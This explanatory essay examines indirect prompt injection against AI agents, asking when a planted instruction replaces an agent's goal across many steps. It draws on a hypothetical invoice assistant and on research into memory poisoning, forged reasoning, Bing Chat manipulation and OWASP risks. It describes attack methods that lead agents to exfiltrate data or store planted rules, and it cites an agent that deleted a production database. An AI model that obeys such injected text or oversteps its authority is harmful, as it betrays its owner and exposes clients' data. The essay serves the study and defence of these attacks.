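# Prompt injection as the replacement of an AI agent's goal over many steps

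## How agents read, act and remember

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, the instructions of the people it works for. If the software only answers questions, the damage is limited to a bad answer. An AI agent also sends mail, edits files, runs programs and keeps notes for later, so an injected instruction can affect many steps of its work and possibly later jobs. How far that influence reaches depends a good deal on how agents handle text.

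### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any external function the model can call, such as a web search or a mail program.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a tool call or a final message to the user. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

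In a hypothetical example, the owner of a small firm asks her AI assistant, which has access to her mailbox and accounts folder, to process the month's invoices.

1. The assistant lists the billing mail, and the list joins the prompt.
2. It opens the messages. One of them, apparently from a supplier, contains a paragraph about a new procedure under which a copy of every outgoing invoice goes to an outside address. The paragraph joins the prompt along with everything else.
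3. It corrects the draft invoices where clients have reported changes.
4. It sends the invoices, either to the clients alone or to the clients and the outside address.
5. It reports to the owner that the invoices have gone out.

The owner's request is the user's task. The attacker's objective is to receive the invoices, and the attacker needed only the ability to send an email to pursue it. The clients get their invoices and the report in step 5 is true whichever way step 4 goes. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) includes a very similar test, in which an email about a revised workflow for client proposals contains an instruction to copy an outside address on all client correspondence.

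### One stream of text

The working context is the text the model can see at a given step. In Codex it begins with a system message, the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. These are followed by a description of file and network permissions, any general instructions from the user, the current folder and the user's request. The loop then adds the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' results. Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with the previous one, unaltered. OpenAI does this for speed, because the server can reuse earlier computation, but it also means that the supplier's injected paragraph, which enters at step 2, is still there word for word at steps 3, 4 and 5.

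Anything the assistant writes after reading the injected instruction also stays in the context. Codex gives the model a tool for keeping a plan. If the invoice assistant adds the outside address to its plan, the context holds the instruction twice, once in the attacker's words and once in the assistant's own.

Codex also sends the full history with every request, and the model relies on that text as its record of earlier steps. The user's task is a few lines near the top of this long history. The agent keeps its goal only in the sense that the model uses the history to work out what to do at each step. Anyone who can add text to the history therefore has some chance of changing what the agent does next.

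Models can follow instructions that appear in untrusted input. Willison's April 2023 blog post *Prompt injection* reduces this flaw to one line of code, in which an application joins its own instructions to the input and runs the model on the combined text. In his example, the application's instructions were to translate the input into French and return it in a fixed data format, but the input contained an instruction to use pirate English instead. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 returned pirate English in the specified format, so it followed the application's instruction about format but not the one about French.

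Current systems label the parts of the context. OpenAI's interface gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool results enter as a separate type of item. These labels indicate how much weight a passage deserves, but they do not by themselves prevent the model from acting on an instruction inside a tool result. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks the parties to an agent's work as developer, operator, user and environment, and argues that most agents treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy even though it ranks last. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and regards it as the root cause of injection through tools. Chu also writes that tool outputs typically return to the context with no explicit trust marking. This fits Codex only loosely, because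 Codex does mark them as tool outputs, so the difficulty there is whether the model treats them accordingly.

Protecting an agent from injected instructions is hard because the agent has to let what it reads change its behaviour. If a client writes to say that their billing address has moved, the assistant should use the new address. An attacker's message can look much the same, since it is also a polite request from an outsider about where invoices should go. An assistant that ignored all such requests would be safe from this attack but useless for billing.

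### Sessions and stored memory

A session is one run of an agent, and the agent's working context is lost when it ends. A session may include several requests. When a Codex user sends a follow-up message, the program includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt, so if an owner next asks for payment reminders, the assistant still has the supplier's email in its context. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text per call. An agent that nears this limit usually replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction.

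Stored memory is information that the agent keeps outside the working context and receives again in later sessions. The agent writes it with an ordinary tool call that saves a line to a file or database. Later, either the surrounding program loads the notes when a session starts, or the agent looks them up when they seem relevant. In a guide, Anthropic describes both patterns in Claude Code, its coding agent, which receives one file of project notes at the start and finds other files as it needs them. The guide also describes a Claude model playing Pokémon that kept tallies over thousands of game steps. When its context was reset, it read its own notes and continued training runs in the game that lasted hours.

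None of this changes the model itself. Memory is more text, which the agent later reads without its original context. Suppose the invoice assistant ends its session by saving a note that copies of outgoing invoices go to the outside address. A month later, a new session loads the note without the supplier's email, so the note looks like the owner's preference. It has become a standing rule, an instruction that the agent keeps and applies to later tasks.

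*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tests this sequence. A user gives the agent an outside document and asks a harmless question about it, and the agent may save a rule from the document as though the user had asked for it. When the user later requests something unrelated, such as a calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account to the attendees. In the experiments, the rule arrives in text, images or PDF files, and data leaks through email, calendars, shared documents or forms.

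Chu sorts attacks by whether the planting and the harm occur within one model call, within one session or across sessions. Cross-session attacks are hard to investigate afterwards because the planting looks like a normal memory write, the harm follows a normal memory read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

### Injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the application, and indirect when someone with no authority over the agent places the instruction in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or the supplier's email.

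A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Usage varies. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes jailbreaks, which make a harmful request look benign, from injections, which make input look like a system-level instruction. For agents, the user's role is a more useful distinction. The user tries to misuse the model in a jailbreak but is the victim of an indirect injection, which may request an action that is harmless in itself. A user might well want copies of her invoices sent to an accountant, for example, and the assistant should then send them. Training a model to refuse dangerous content does little against such an injection, because only the source of the instruction makes the action wrong.

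### From a printed string to a poisoned note

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two direct attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. "Prompt leaking" got the model to reveal an application's hidden instructions. "Goal hijacking" made the model print a string of the attacker's choosing instead of doing the task in its prompt, such as correcting the grammar of a sentence. The "goal" was therefore that of a single prompt, not one an agent pursues over many steps. Across 35 application prompts, goal hijacking worked in 58.6% of attempts on text-davinci-002. Rates for the four other models ran from 13.8% to 30.5% and did not rise steadily with size, so the paper's finding that more capable models are more vulnerable depends heavily on the text-davinci-002 result. Attacks succeeded 49.3% of the time when the string was a violent sentence and 70.0% when it was a harmless one.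 This is some early support for the point about invoices, that models are less likely to resist instructions with nothing objectionable in them.

These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of runs in which the attacker's objective comes about. Interpreting them requires knowing what the study counts as the objective. For Perez and Ribeiro, it was a string on a screen. With the invoice assistant, a tester could count every run in which at least one copy reaches the outside address, or only runs in which every invoice does. If the assistant copies the stranger on one message but not on later ones, the attack succeeds only by the first measure. A tester could also count runs in which the assistant starts to comply, which gives the attempt rate.

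Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, argued that an application which retrieves documents blurs the line between data and instructions. An outsider can therefore steer it without typing anything into it, by placing text in documents it is likely to retrieve. To show this, they built an assistant on GPT-4 with mock versions of search, email, an address book and a simple memory. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat on web pages stored on their own machines. Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them took effect when they came from a web page.

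In most of these demonstrations, the model kept following the injected instruction for the rest of the conversation. The attacker did not have to script the details. In one Bing Chat session, the attacker instructed the model to learn the user's real name and to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but did not specify any technique or topic. Bing Chat answered a question about the next day's weather, asked whether the user had plans, moved on to the user's job and, on hearing that the user was a journalist, asked about pen names. In discussing some false summaries, Greshake and colleagues also suggested that the model might have been "re-poisoning itself" with its own earlier answers.

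An injection can also persist in an agent's memory. In one study's demonstration, an injection led a GPT-4 assistant to save part of the attack text in its memory. After a reset the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injection took effect again. The demonstration was modest, since the injection only made the assistant talk like a pirate and the user had to ask for the memory. Not every injection in the study lasted. Those aimed at the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot were sensitive to the surrounding code and much weaker inside larger programs.

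Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. They wrote that measuring these in open-ended conversations would require studying how often users' requests trigger the injection and how consistent the manipulation stays over follow-up questions, which they left to later work. But they noted that their attack texts often worked on the first try.

### Longer work, and for whom

Assistants in early 2023 could search, talk and call a few tools. Codex runs commands and edits code on the user's machine, and Bolin says it could make hundreds of tool calls to answer one message. Anthropic describes tasks that take from tens of minutes to several hours, with notes that carry a project's state from one session to the next. An injected instruction can now affect far more of an agent's steps.

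Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect known as "context rot". Over a long job, an agent could lose track of the attacker's paragraph or the owner's original request, and the design of the loop doesn't determine which it loses first.

An agent that follows an injected instruction may break down, take one wrong action and return to its task, or competently pursue the attacker's goal. Some injections by Greshake and colleagues were meant to cause the first outcome. They had Bing Chat do slow background work before each reply, and it often timed out without answering. A test that checks only whether the agent printed a given string can show little more than the second outcome.

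*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence of this last outcome on a small scale. A GPT-5 assistant helped simulated users choose among three options, such as competing products. The provider of one option controlled only the text attached to it and knew nothing about the user. The provider used that text to instruct the assistant to keep the option in focus, connect it to what the assistant knew of the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. Six models played the users in three test environments, and in all 18 combinations they chose the provider's option more often than when its text was neutral. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points, counting every scheduled run, including those in which the assistant recommended nothing.

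The users were models, the provider's option always met their core requirements, and each of these runs allowed only one proposal and one decision, so the runs don't show an agent working for an attacker for hours. Still, the assistant was working normally when it used what it knew about the user to argue for an option that someone else had picked. The invoice assistant has more steps to complete and more chances to go wrong. After reading the supplier's email, it might stall, copy a stranger on one message, or run the month's billing without a mistake while copying the stranger on every message.

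## What counts as replacing an agent's goal

How much damage an injection does is a separate question from whether it replaces the agent's goal. An invoice assistant that an attacker has caused to copy a stranger on every message harms its owner, but it may still be working for her. It prepares the right invoices and writes to the clients as it would have anyway, and the attacker has gained only an extra name in the copy field. An attack success rate measures only the damage. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts an attack as successful when the run as a whole meets a condition for the attacker's task, and either a single email or a week of sustained work could meet that condition.

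### A definition by behaviour

In goal substitution, the agent chooses its later actions, over several steps, based on how well they serve the attacker's objective. Benchmark designers use related terms, such as "objective drifting" and "task injection," for some attacks that aim to cause this.

The definition depends only on what the agent does, whatever happens inside the model. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat goals in general this way in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, with no further tuning of the model. The model needs neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it. Asking the agent what its goal is would not settle the matter, because a compromised model can invent a justification for what it has done, as He and colleagues warn.

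An agent's goal counts as replaced only if the agent pursues the new goal competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in unfamiliar conditions from one that competently advances the wrong goal. Better prediction helps a system that fails because it predicts the results of its actions badly, but it also makes a system's plans more effective when they serve the wrong goal. A more capable model might fix an assistant that stalls after reading the supplier's email, but it would also make a hijacked assistant better at getting the invoices out.

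A behavioural definition is difficult to apply because several goals can fit the same behaviour, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that copies the stranger on every invoice may have the goal of keeping the stranger informed, but it may also be following a rule about copying or have mistaken the stranger for the firm's accountant. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to find situations where they would lead to different actions.

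### Outcomes that fall short

The mildest outcome is a single wrong action. The assistant reads the email, forwards one invoice to the outside address and returns to the billing, and the forwarding doesn't affect anything it does later. The attacker may still get what they wanted if that invoice was the valuable one.

An injection can also change an argument in a legitimate tool call, which is a value the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. He and colleagues distinguish "control flow-based" attacks, which need tools that the user's task does not, from "data flow-based" attacks, which only alter the arguments of calls the agent would make anyway. Data flow-based attacks are generally harder to stop, since taking tools away from the agent does not help when the attack needs only the tools that the user's task needs. Suppose the supplier's email leads the assistant to print a different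 bank account on every invoice. All the clients then pay the attacker, although the assistant follows the same steps as it would without the injection.

An added task gives the agent extra work on top of its owner's task. The assistant sends the invoices correctly but also exports the client list to the outside address, which might mean finding the list, converting it and attaching it to a message. During these steps, the assistant chooses actions for the attacker's benefit, as it would under goal substitution. An added task differs from goal substitution in priority, because the assistant still completes the owner's task and fits the added one around it.

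A standing rule lasts longer but can involve much less thought. An assistant that has saved the note about copies may apply it every month for a year without any idea of what the copies are for. It carries out the action whenever the rule's condition is met, and the attacker gets only what the rule specifies.

An agent with a false belief still pursues its owner's goal, but does so badly. If an owner asks her assistant to send copies to her accountant, and a forged email gives a new address for the accountant, the assistant will send the copies there because it is trying to do what she asked. Outside text is supposed to inform an agent's beliefs about how to carry out a task. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and write to Alice if it is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page's language can legitimately determine which of them gets the message,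 but nothing on the page should cause the agent to write to Carol.

At the far end of this range, the user hands over the choice of task. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list in a file that outsiders can edit, an attacker can get almost anything done by adding an item. He and colleagues exclude such cases from their defence. It would also be odd to call them goal substitution, because the agent is doing what the user told it to do.

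### Tests for a replaced goal

One sign of a replaced goal is that the agent plans steps the attacker never wrote. Suppose the email asks only that the sender receive a full picture of what the firm's clients owe. The assistant opens the accounts folder, finds the unpaid invoices, recalculates the balances that are out of date and sends a table. Such planning rules out a single wrong action or a changed argument, since neither requires the agent to plan for the attacker, but it does not rule out an added task. The Bing Chat session in which the model worked out how to get the user's real name through conversation would also show this sign, because the attacker had specified an aim and a manner but not the steps.

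The agent might also work around obstacles. If the outside address rejects the message, an assistant following a standing rule records the failure and moves on, perhaps after retrying, whereas one pursuing the attacker's objective looks for another way to deliver the same information, perhaps a shared link or a second address in the supplier's signature. A plain retry is weak evidence of a replaced goal, because agents often repeat a failed call whatever the call was for. A change of method is stronger evidence if it makes sense only given the attacker's purpose.

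Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the contrast between a rule and a goal formally. They studied game-playing agents that had learned the wrong goal in training. Let τ be the record of a run. One hypothesis is that an agent optimising some reward *R* produced it, and the other is that a "device" *d* did, meaning a fixed way of behaving that optimises nothing. The probability of the run under each hypothesis is a weighted sum over the possible rewards or devices:

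p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The η terms are prior weights, which express how plausible each reward or device was before anyone saw the run. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over the agent's runs. Langosco and colleagues computed both sums in a small grid world. Listing every reward and rule that might govern an invoice assistant is impractical, but the obstacle test applies the same idea informally. A sudden switch to shared links is very unlikely under a fixed copying rule but fairly likely if the assistant's goal is to get the invoices out.

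A further test is whether the agent gives up the user's task when it conflicts with the attacker's. If forty invoices are waiting and the mail service will accept only forty more messages that day, copies included, an assistant with an added task sends the clients their invoices and drops or postpones the copies. An assistant whose goal has been replaced sends the copies and leaves the clients waiting. Only this test rules out an added task, and it works only when the agent can't complete both tasks. Otherwise, an agent that puts the attacker first and one that puts the user first can produce identical runs. A mixed result, such as twenty clients served and twenty copies sent, would suggest that the agent has no settled order of priority.

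The last test is whether the agent continues once the injected text is out of view, for instance after compaction. This rules out an agent that only reacts to the text each time the model reads it. It does not rule out a standing rule, which persists by definition, though how readily agents adopt rules from memory is a question for experiment. The tester also has to account for the agent's own writing. If the assistant has put the outside address into its plan, deleting the supplier's email leaves the plan in place. If the tester deletes the plan, the notes and every other trace, the attacker's objective is gone, because the injection never altered the model. An agent that passes this test has therefore written the objective into its own text.

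A false belief can produce all of this behavior. An assistant convinced that the owner urgently wants her accountant to have the figures would plan how to send them, look for another route when the address failed, put the copies ahead of the clients and record the matter in its notes. To tell whether the assistant is only deceived, the tester has to correct the belief by having the owner write, in her own message, that the address does not belong to her accountant and should receive nothing. A deceived assistant stops, while one that works for the attacker might carry on, either openly or while claiming to have stopped.

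He and colleagues have a more automatic way to separate information from command. They rerun a step after weakening the instructions in the outside text but keeping its facts. If the agent still makes the same call, the user's request was probably driving it, and if the call disappears, the outside text was. In the accountant case, the agent should still make the call, because the owner had asked for copies. If the idea of copying had come only from the supplier's email, the call should disappear. The method examines one call at a time, so it can trace a step to the attacker without showing that a series of steps serves a goal. The method also has trouble with text that presents a demand as company procedure, because such text is both a supposed fact about the firm and a command.

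### A confused deputy or a new goal

Some would say that every hijacked agent is mistaken about who is speaking. This view borrows from an old problem in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

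Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It was meant to use the company's permission to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which permission the operating system should apply to each. The remedy is to give the program a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so that users can pass on only permissions they already have.

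David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, and makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully remove the weakness and advises them to limit the harm it can do.

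Neither writer says that the deputy means well. Hardy's compiler put its output in the file it was given, as designed, and had no loyalty to lose. To turn the comparison into a claim about an agent's goal, one has to add a premise about what the agent is trying to do:

1. The assistant acts to carry out the wishes of its principal, the party it works for.
2. It cannot reliably tell which passages in its context come from that party.
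3. The attacker's paragraph reads like something the principal has asked for or approved.
4. The assistant therefore follows the paragraph in an attempt to serve the principal. It has made a mistake about authority, and its goal is unchanged.

The second premise has good support from David C's account of how models work and from the agents in Chu's survey that trust text from their surroundings. *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team exercise with agents that had tools and memory, also reports cases in which agents complied with people who were not their owners. But compliance does not establish the first premise, because an agent would also comply if it mistook a stranger for its owner or obeyed whoever spoke last.

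The best reply to this reading uses David C's own argument against its first premise. If the model contains no boundary between the owner's words and the attacker's, it is hard to see why obeying the owner would be its real aim and obeying the attacker a mistake. Some injections are also hard to explain as mistakes. The Bing Chat model had instructions to avoid arousing the user's suspicion, which it could hardly have taken for the user's own wish. A defender of the confused deputy reading can answer that the model mistook the web page for its developer, who outranks the user. That may be right, but for almost any instruction a defender could name a principal the model might have mistaken for its source, which makes the explanation difficult to test.

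On the rival reading, whatever organises an agent's actions is its goal:

1. An agent's goal is the outcome that best explains and predicts its actions as circumstances change.
2. In a run that passes the tests above, that outcome is the attacker's objective.
3. Where a goal came from has no bearing on whether an agent has it. The owner's request also reached the assistant as a few lines of text.
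4. The attacker's objective is therefore the agent's goal for as long as it organises the run.

The third premise is the strongest part of this argument. The model received the owner's task and the attacker's task in the same form, even though people tend to think of the owner's as the assistant's own and the attacker's as foreign.

One objection to the behavioural reading is that it seems to mistake a sub-goal for the goal above it. An employee might receive a forged memo from head office and spend a week shipping files to a thief. She plans the work, finds another courier when the first one cancels, and neglects her usual duties because the memo told her to. Everything she does that week serves the theft, yet nobody would say she had changed sides. She ships the files because she is trying to do her job, so we can also predict that she will stop when the real head office calls.

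The owner's correction helps decide between the two readings only if the assistant disregards it. If the assistant understands the correction and keeps sending invoices to the stranger, the claim that it is still trying to obey her becomes hard to defend. If it stops, both readings remain possible, because a defender of the behavioural reading can say that her new message has in turn replaced the attacker's objective.

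A run counts as goal substitution if the attacker's objective governs the agent's choice of steps, whether or not the agent is still trying to obey its owner. The difference does matter for fixing the problem. If agents are confused deputies, which try to obey the owner but mistake who is speaking, reliably showing them who is speaking should prevent most hijackings. If they follow any sufficiently forceful text, labeling the text will help only as far as training has taught them to heed the label.

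### Compared with a goal learned in training

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal with no attacker involved. In CoinRun, a video game used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully past enemies and obstacles to the end. The agent's "behavioural objective" was to move right, rather than the "intended objective" of getting the coin. This failure, in which the abilities learned in training carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not, is called goal misgeneralisation.

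He and colleagues write an agent's action at step *t* as A_t ~ π(· | H_t), where π is the policy, which is the model, and H_t is the working context. A hijacking differs from the CoinRun failure because the injection changes H_t and leaves π alone, while in CoinRun the fault is in π.

| | Hijacked agent | Agent with a wrong goal from training |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is held | In text, either in the working context or in stored memory | In the model's weights, the numbers that training sets |
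| What removes it | Deleting the injected text and everything the agent has derived from it | Further training on cases that separate the right goal from the wrong one |
| Who benefits | The attacker, who chose the objective | Nobody by design |
| How many copies it affects | The runs that read the text or load a memory derived from it | Every copy of the model, whenever the conditions arise |

An injected goal is, in principle, easier to remove than one learned in training, because the hijacked agent's owner can start a new session with a clean memory. Deleting text would not have helped the CoinRun agent, but it pursued the coin far more reliably when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins.

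The number of assistants an injection affects also depends on where it appears. An email to one firm affects one assistant, while a paragraph on a popular web page could affect thousands, each through its own context. A wrong goal learned in training can harm outsiders or be useful to them. For example, someone who knew that an agent always runs to the right could arrange the level to take advantage of this.

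The line between weights and text is less clear than in the table. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt containing ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values each. The model was supposed to ask for the unknowns and then give the answer. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was, although the prompt told it to answer once it had all the values. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as querying the user at least once before answering. There was no attacker, and the examples in the prompt had induced the goal, so a different prompt could have removed it.

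Another example from Shah and colleagues suggests a closer connection between the two failures. Another research team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside a partner that always knew the order. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always got the order wrong, the agent followed the new partner, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. The agent had learned to follow its partner, which in training had always meant visiting the spheres in the correct order.

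Susceptibility to injection may have a similar origin. If nearly all the instructions in a model's training came from someone entitled to give them, then "follow the instructions in the text" and "follow my principal's instructions" would have earned the same reward, and the model could have learned the former. This conjecture offers a third account of the hijacked assistant, in which it never had the goal of serving its owner in particular. The injection would have changed its task but not its goal of following instructions, which was wrong from the start.

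### OWASP's category and AgentFence's boundary

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software risks, calls the redirection of an agent "Agent Goal Hijack". The risk comes first, as ASI01, in the list for agents that OWASP released in December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives the example of hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into tools for leaking data. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the project's chair, gives OWASP's short definition on a page still marked as a release candidate. In that definition, attackers manipulate an agent's natural-language input "to affect and alter its intended goals", and the results include leaked data, manipulated outputs and hijacked workflows. A later slide describes it more simply as an agent being steered towards someone else's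 objectives.

Read strictly, this describes goal substitution, but the slides' example is much weaker. A user asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an email thread, and a hidden passage in the thread asks for a reply containing the whole conversation and earlier attachments. Copilot compiles and sends them. The attacker specified what to send, Copilot met no obstacle, and the example doesn't show what it would have done if the summary and the leak had been in conflict. By the tests above, this is a wrong action or a short added task. Another slide calls the entry "Agent Behavior Hijack", which fits the example better. The vendor LatticeFlow's restatement widens the category further to cover an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways", though it also refers to the agent's multi-step behaviour.

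OWASP spreads the outcomes that fall short of goal substitution over several entries. Changed arguments also appear under tool misuse (ASI02), where attackers influence which tool the agent chooses or the values passed to it. False beliefs and standing rules belong mostly under memory and context poisoning (ASI06), which covers planted knowledge and behaviour triggered in later sessions. The entry for rogue agents (ASI10) may come closest to describing a fully replaced goal. It covers agents that depart from their purpose because of repeated injections or other causes, and that may evade monitoring and generate new actions of their own. Its example is a coding agent that deleted a production database without an attacker's involvement. OWASP's categories are useful for deciding what to defend against, but a report that an incident was a "goal hijack" is little evidence that the agent's goal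 had changed.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether an agent stays within its "goal and authority envelope", which means pursuing the correct goal with only the tools, permissions and sources of instruction it is entitled to use. An agent can depart from its goal without exceeding its authority, as the invoice assistant does when it sends a copy to the stranger using the mail program it is allowed to use. The reverse is also possible. If the assistant broke into a locked folder to finish the billing sooner, it would exceed its authority while still pursuing the owner's goal.

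The study put eight agent designs, all running on the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, through 14 classes of attack on 91 research questions. It recorded a "break" whenever the log of a run showed a violation of the boundary. Violations of the agent's stored state or objective made up 31% of breaks. Actions on behalf of the wrong principal accounted for 27%, forbidden tools or unsafe arguments for 24%, and wrong answers traceable to the attack for 18%. These categories roughly match the distinctions drawn here, except that the 31% includes both replaced goals and standing rules, where the agent only stored an instruction or a policy override.

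Puppala and colleagues also found that designs prone to confusion about authority tended to be prone to objective hijacking (a correlation of about 0.63). They suggest that unclear trust boundaries underlie both. That would fit the confused-deputy reading, although a correlation cannot show that the confusion came first. The figures also need some caution because the paper labels all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its own rule requires a break rate of at least 30%, yet it puts the average rate for that class below 20%.

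The larger limitation for the question of goals is that each run ended as soon as the agent left its boundary. The results therefore don't show whether the agent would have returned after one step or kept working for the attacker.

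## How injected text comes to direct an agent's work

Before an agent can pursue an attacker's objective over many steps, the model has to act on text that arrived as a tool result. In the invoice example, the copying starts only if the assistant acts on the supplier's email even though it is labeled as mail tool output. For the copying to continue through the month's invoices, something must keep the instruction in force after the assistant first accepts it.

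### A learned ranking of sources

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, and the markers that divide it into roles are also tokens. There are roles for the system prompt, the user, tools and the model's own replies, and recent models have another for reasoning, the intermediate thinking they write out before they answer or act. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a model should respond to user text but keep in mind that the user may be hostile, and it should trust its own replies and reasoning and continue from them. It should use the information in tool results but never obey instructions in them.

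A language model has no code that checks permissions before it carries out a request, as an operating system does, so it can only learn from training how much weight to give each role, such as system, user or tool. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an "instruction hierarchy", in which system prompts outrank users and users outrank tool results. Developers now rely on this ranking, but it often fails. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another left the model's output unchanged, and one in which training taught models to rely on a passage's position rather than its role. They also cite evidence that human attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

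How well a model keeps to the ranking depends on who trained it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the system prompt set the goal of maximising a fund's profits, and the user message right after it set a conflicting goal of minimising emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. These models date from 2025, and a user has far more standing than a stranger's email, so the test is a poor guide to how often current agents obey injected text.

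Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might ignore an injected command. The model may detect that the command came from a tool, whatever its wording, or it may match the command to a typical attack from its training. Matching would probably not protect the invoice assistant, because the supplier's request looks like ordinary business.

### Evidence from inside models

To find out what happens when a model reads an injected instruction, researchers have examined its activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded the activations at the end of the prompt twice, once with the user's task alone and once after adding an outside document, and took the difference:

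ΔAct = Act(task and document) − Act(task)

They then trained a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted activations, to tell from this difference whether the document contained an injected task. The training examples used harmless injected tasks such as trivia questions, while the test examples included malicious requests and jailbreaks. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.99, meaning that when given one clean document and one with an injection, they ranked the injected one higher at least 99% of the time.

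The classifiers responded to more than a change of topic. In one test, the clean documents contained the same questions as the injected ones, but as a natural part of the prose. On a small model, classifiers for the later layers still distinguished the two, with an AUC of up to 0.997, while one for an early layer did little better than chance. The signal also weakened when the model had reason to ignore the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B summarise chat logs full of requests and measured how far the logs moved its activations. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt only described the logs as a conversation. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly instructed the model to ignore any instructions in them, which was close to the 0.55 for clean documents.

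Abdelnabi and colleagues call what they detect "task drift", but their evidence shows only that the model has registered an instruction, which is well short of showing that it has a new goal. They had GPT-4 judge whether the models carried out the injected tasks, and the activation distances were about the same whether or not the models did. An assistant that recognized the supplier's request and declined it could therefore set off the detector just as one that obeyed it would.

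Ye and colleagues looked instead for the source that a model attributes to a passage. They took ordinary web text, placed identical passages inside each of five role markers, and trained a linear probe to name the marker from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The "Userness" of a token *t* with activation *h_t* is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role:

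Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

The probe also responds to style. In 200 real conversations, Ye and colleagues relabelled user messages as tool output. Across four open models, the Userness of this text stayed between 76% and 88%, while its score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. Position also affects the scores. Later parts of a long system prompt score progressively lower as system text, and inserting extra system markers made no difference.

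This confusion predicts whether an attack will work. Ye and colleagues put the same request, to upload a private file, into 212 framings and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

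A model can also mistake injected text for its own thinking. In a similar file-stealing test, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, where the rate was 26%. When the attack included forged reasoning in the target model's style, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues also tried forged reasoning on harmful chat requests. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but rewording the forged reasoning to remove the model's style while keeping the argument cut success from 61% to 10%.

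These results support one premise of the confused-deputy reading, that the model cannot reliably identify who is speaking. Forged reasoning fits the rest of that reading poorly, because the model appears to treat a stranger's words as its own conclusion rather than as someone's order. The link between Userness and success might also have other causes, since a framing that makes a command sound like the user's may make it more persuasive in other ways.

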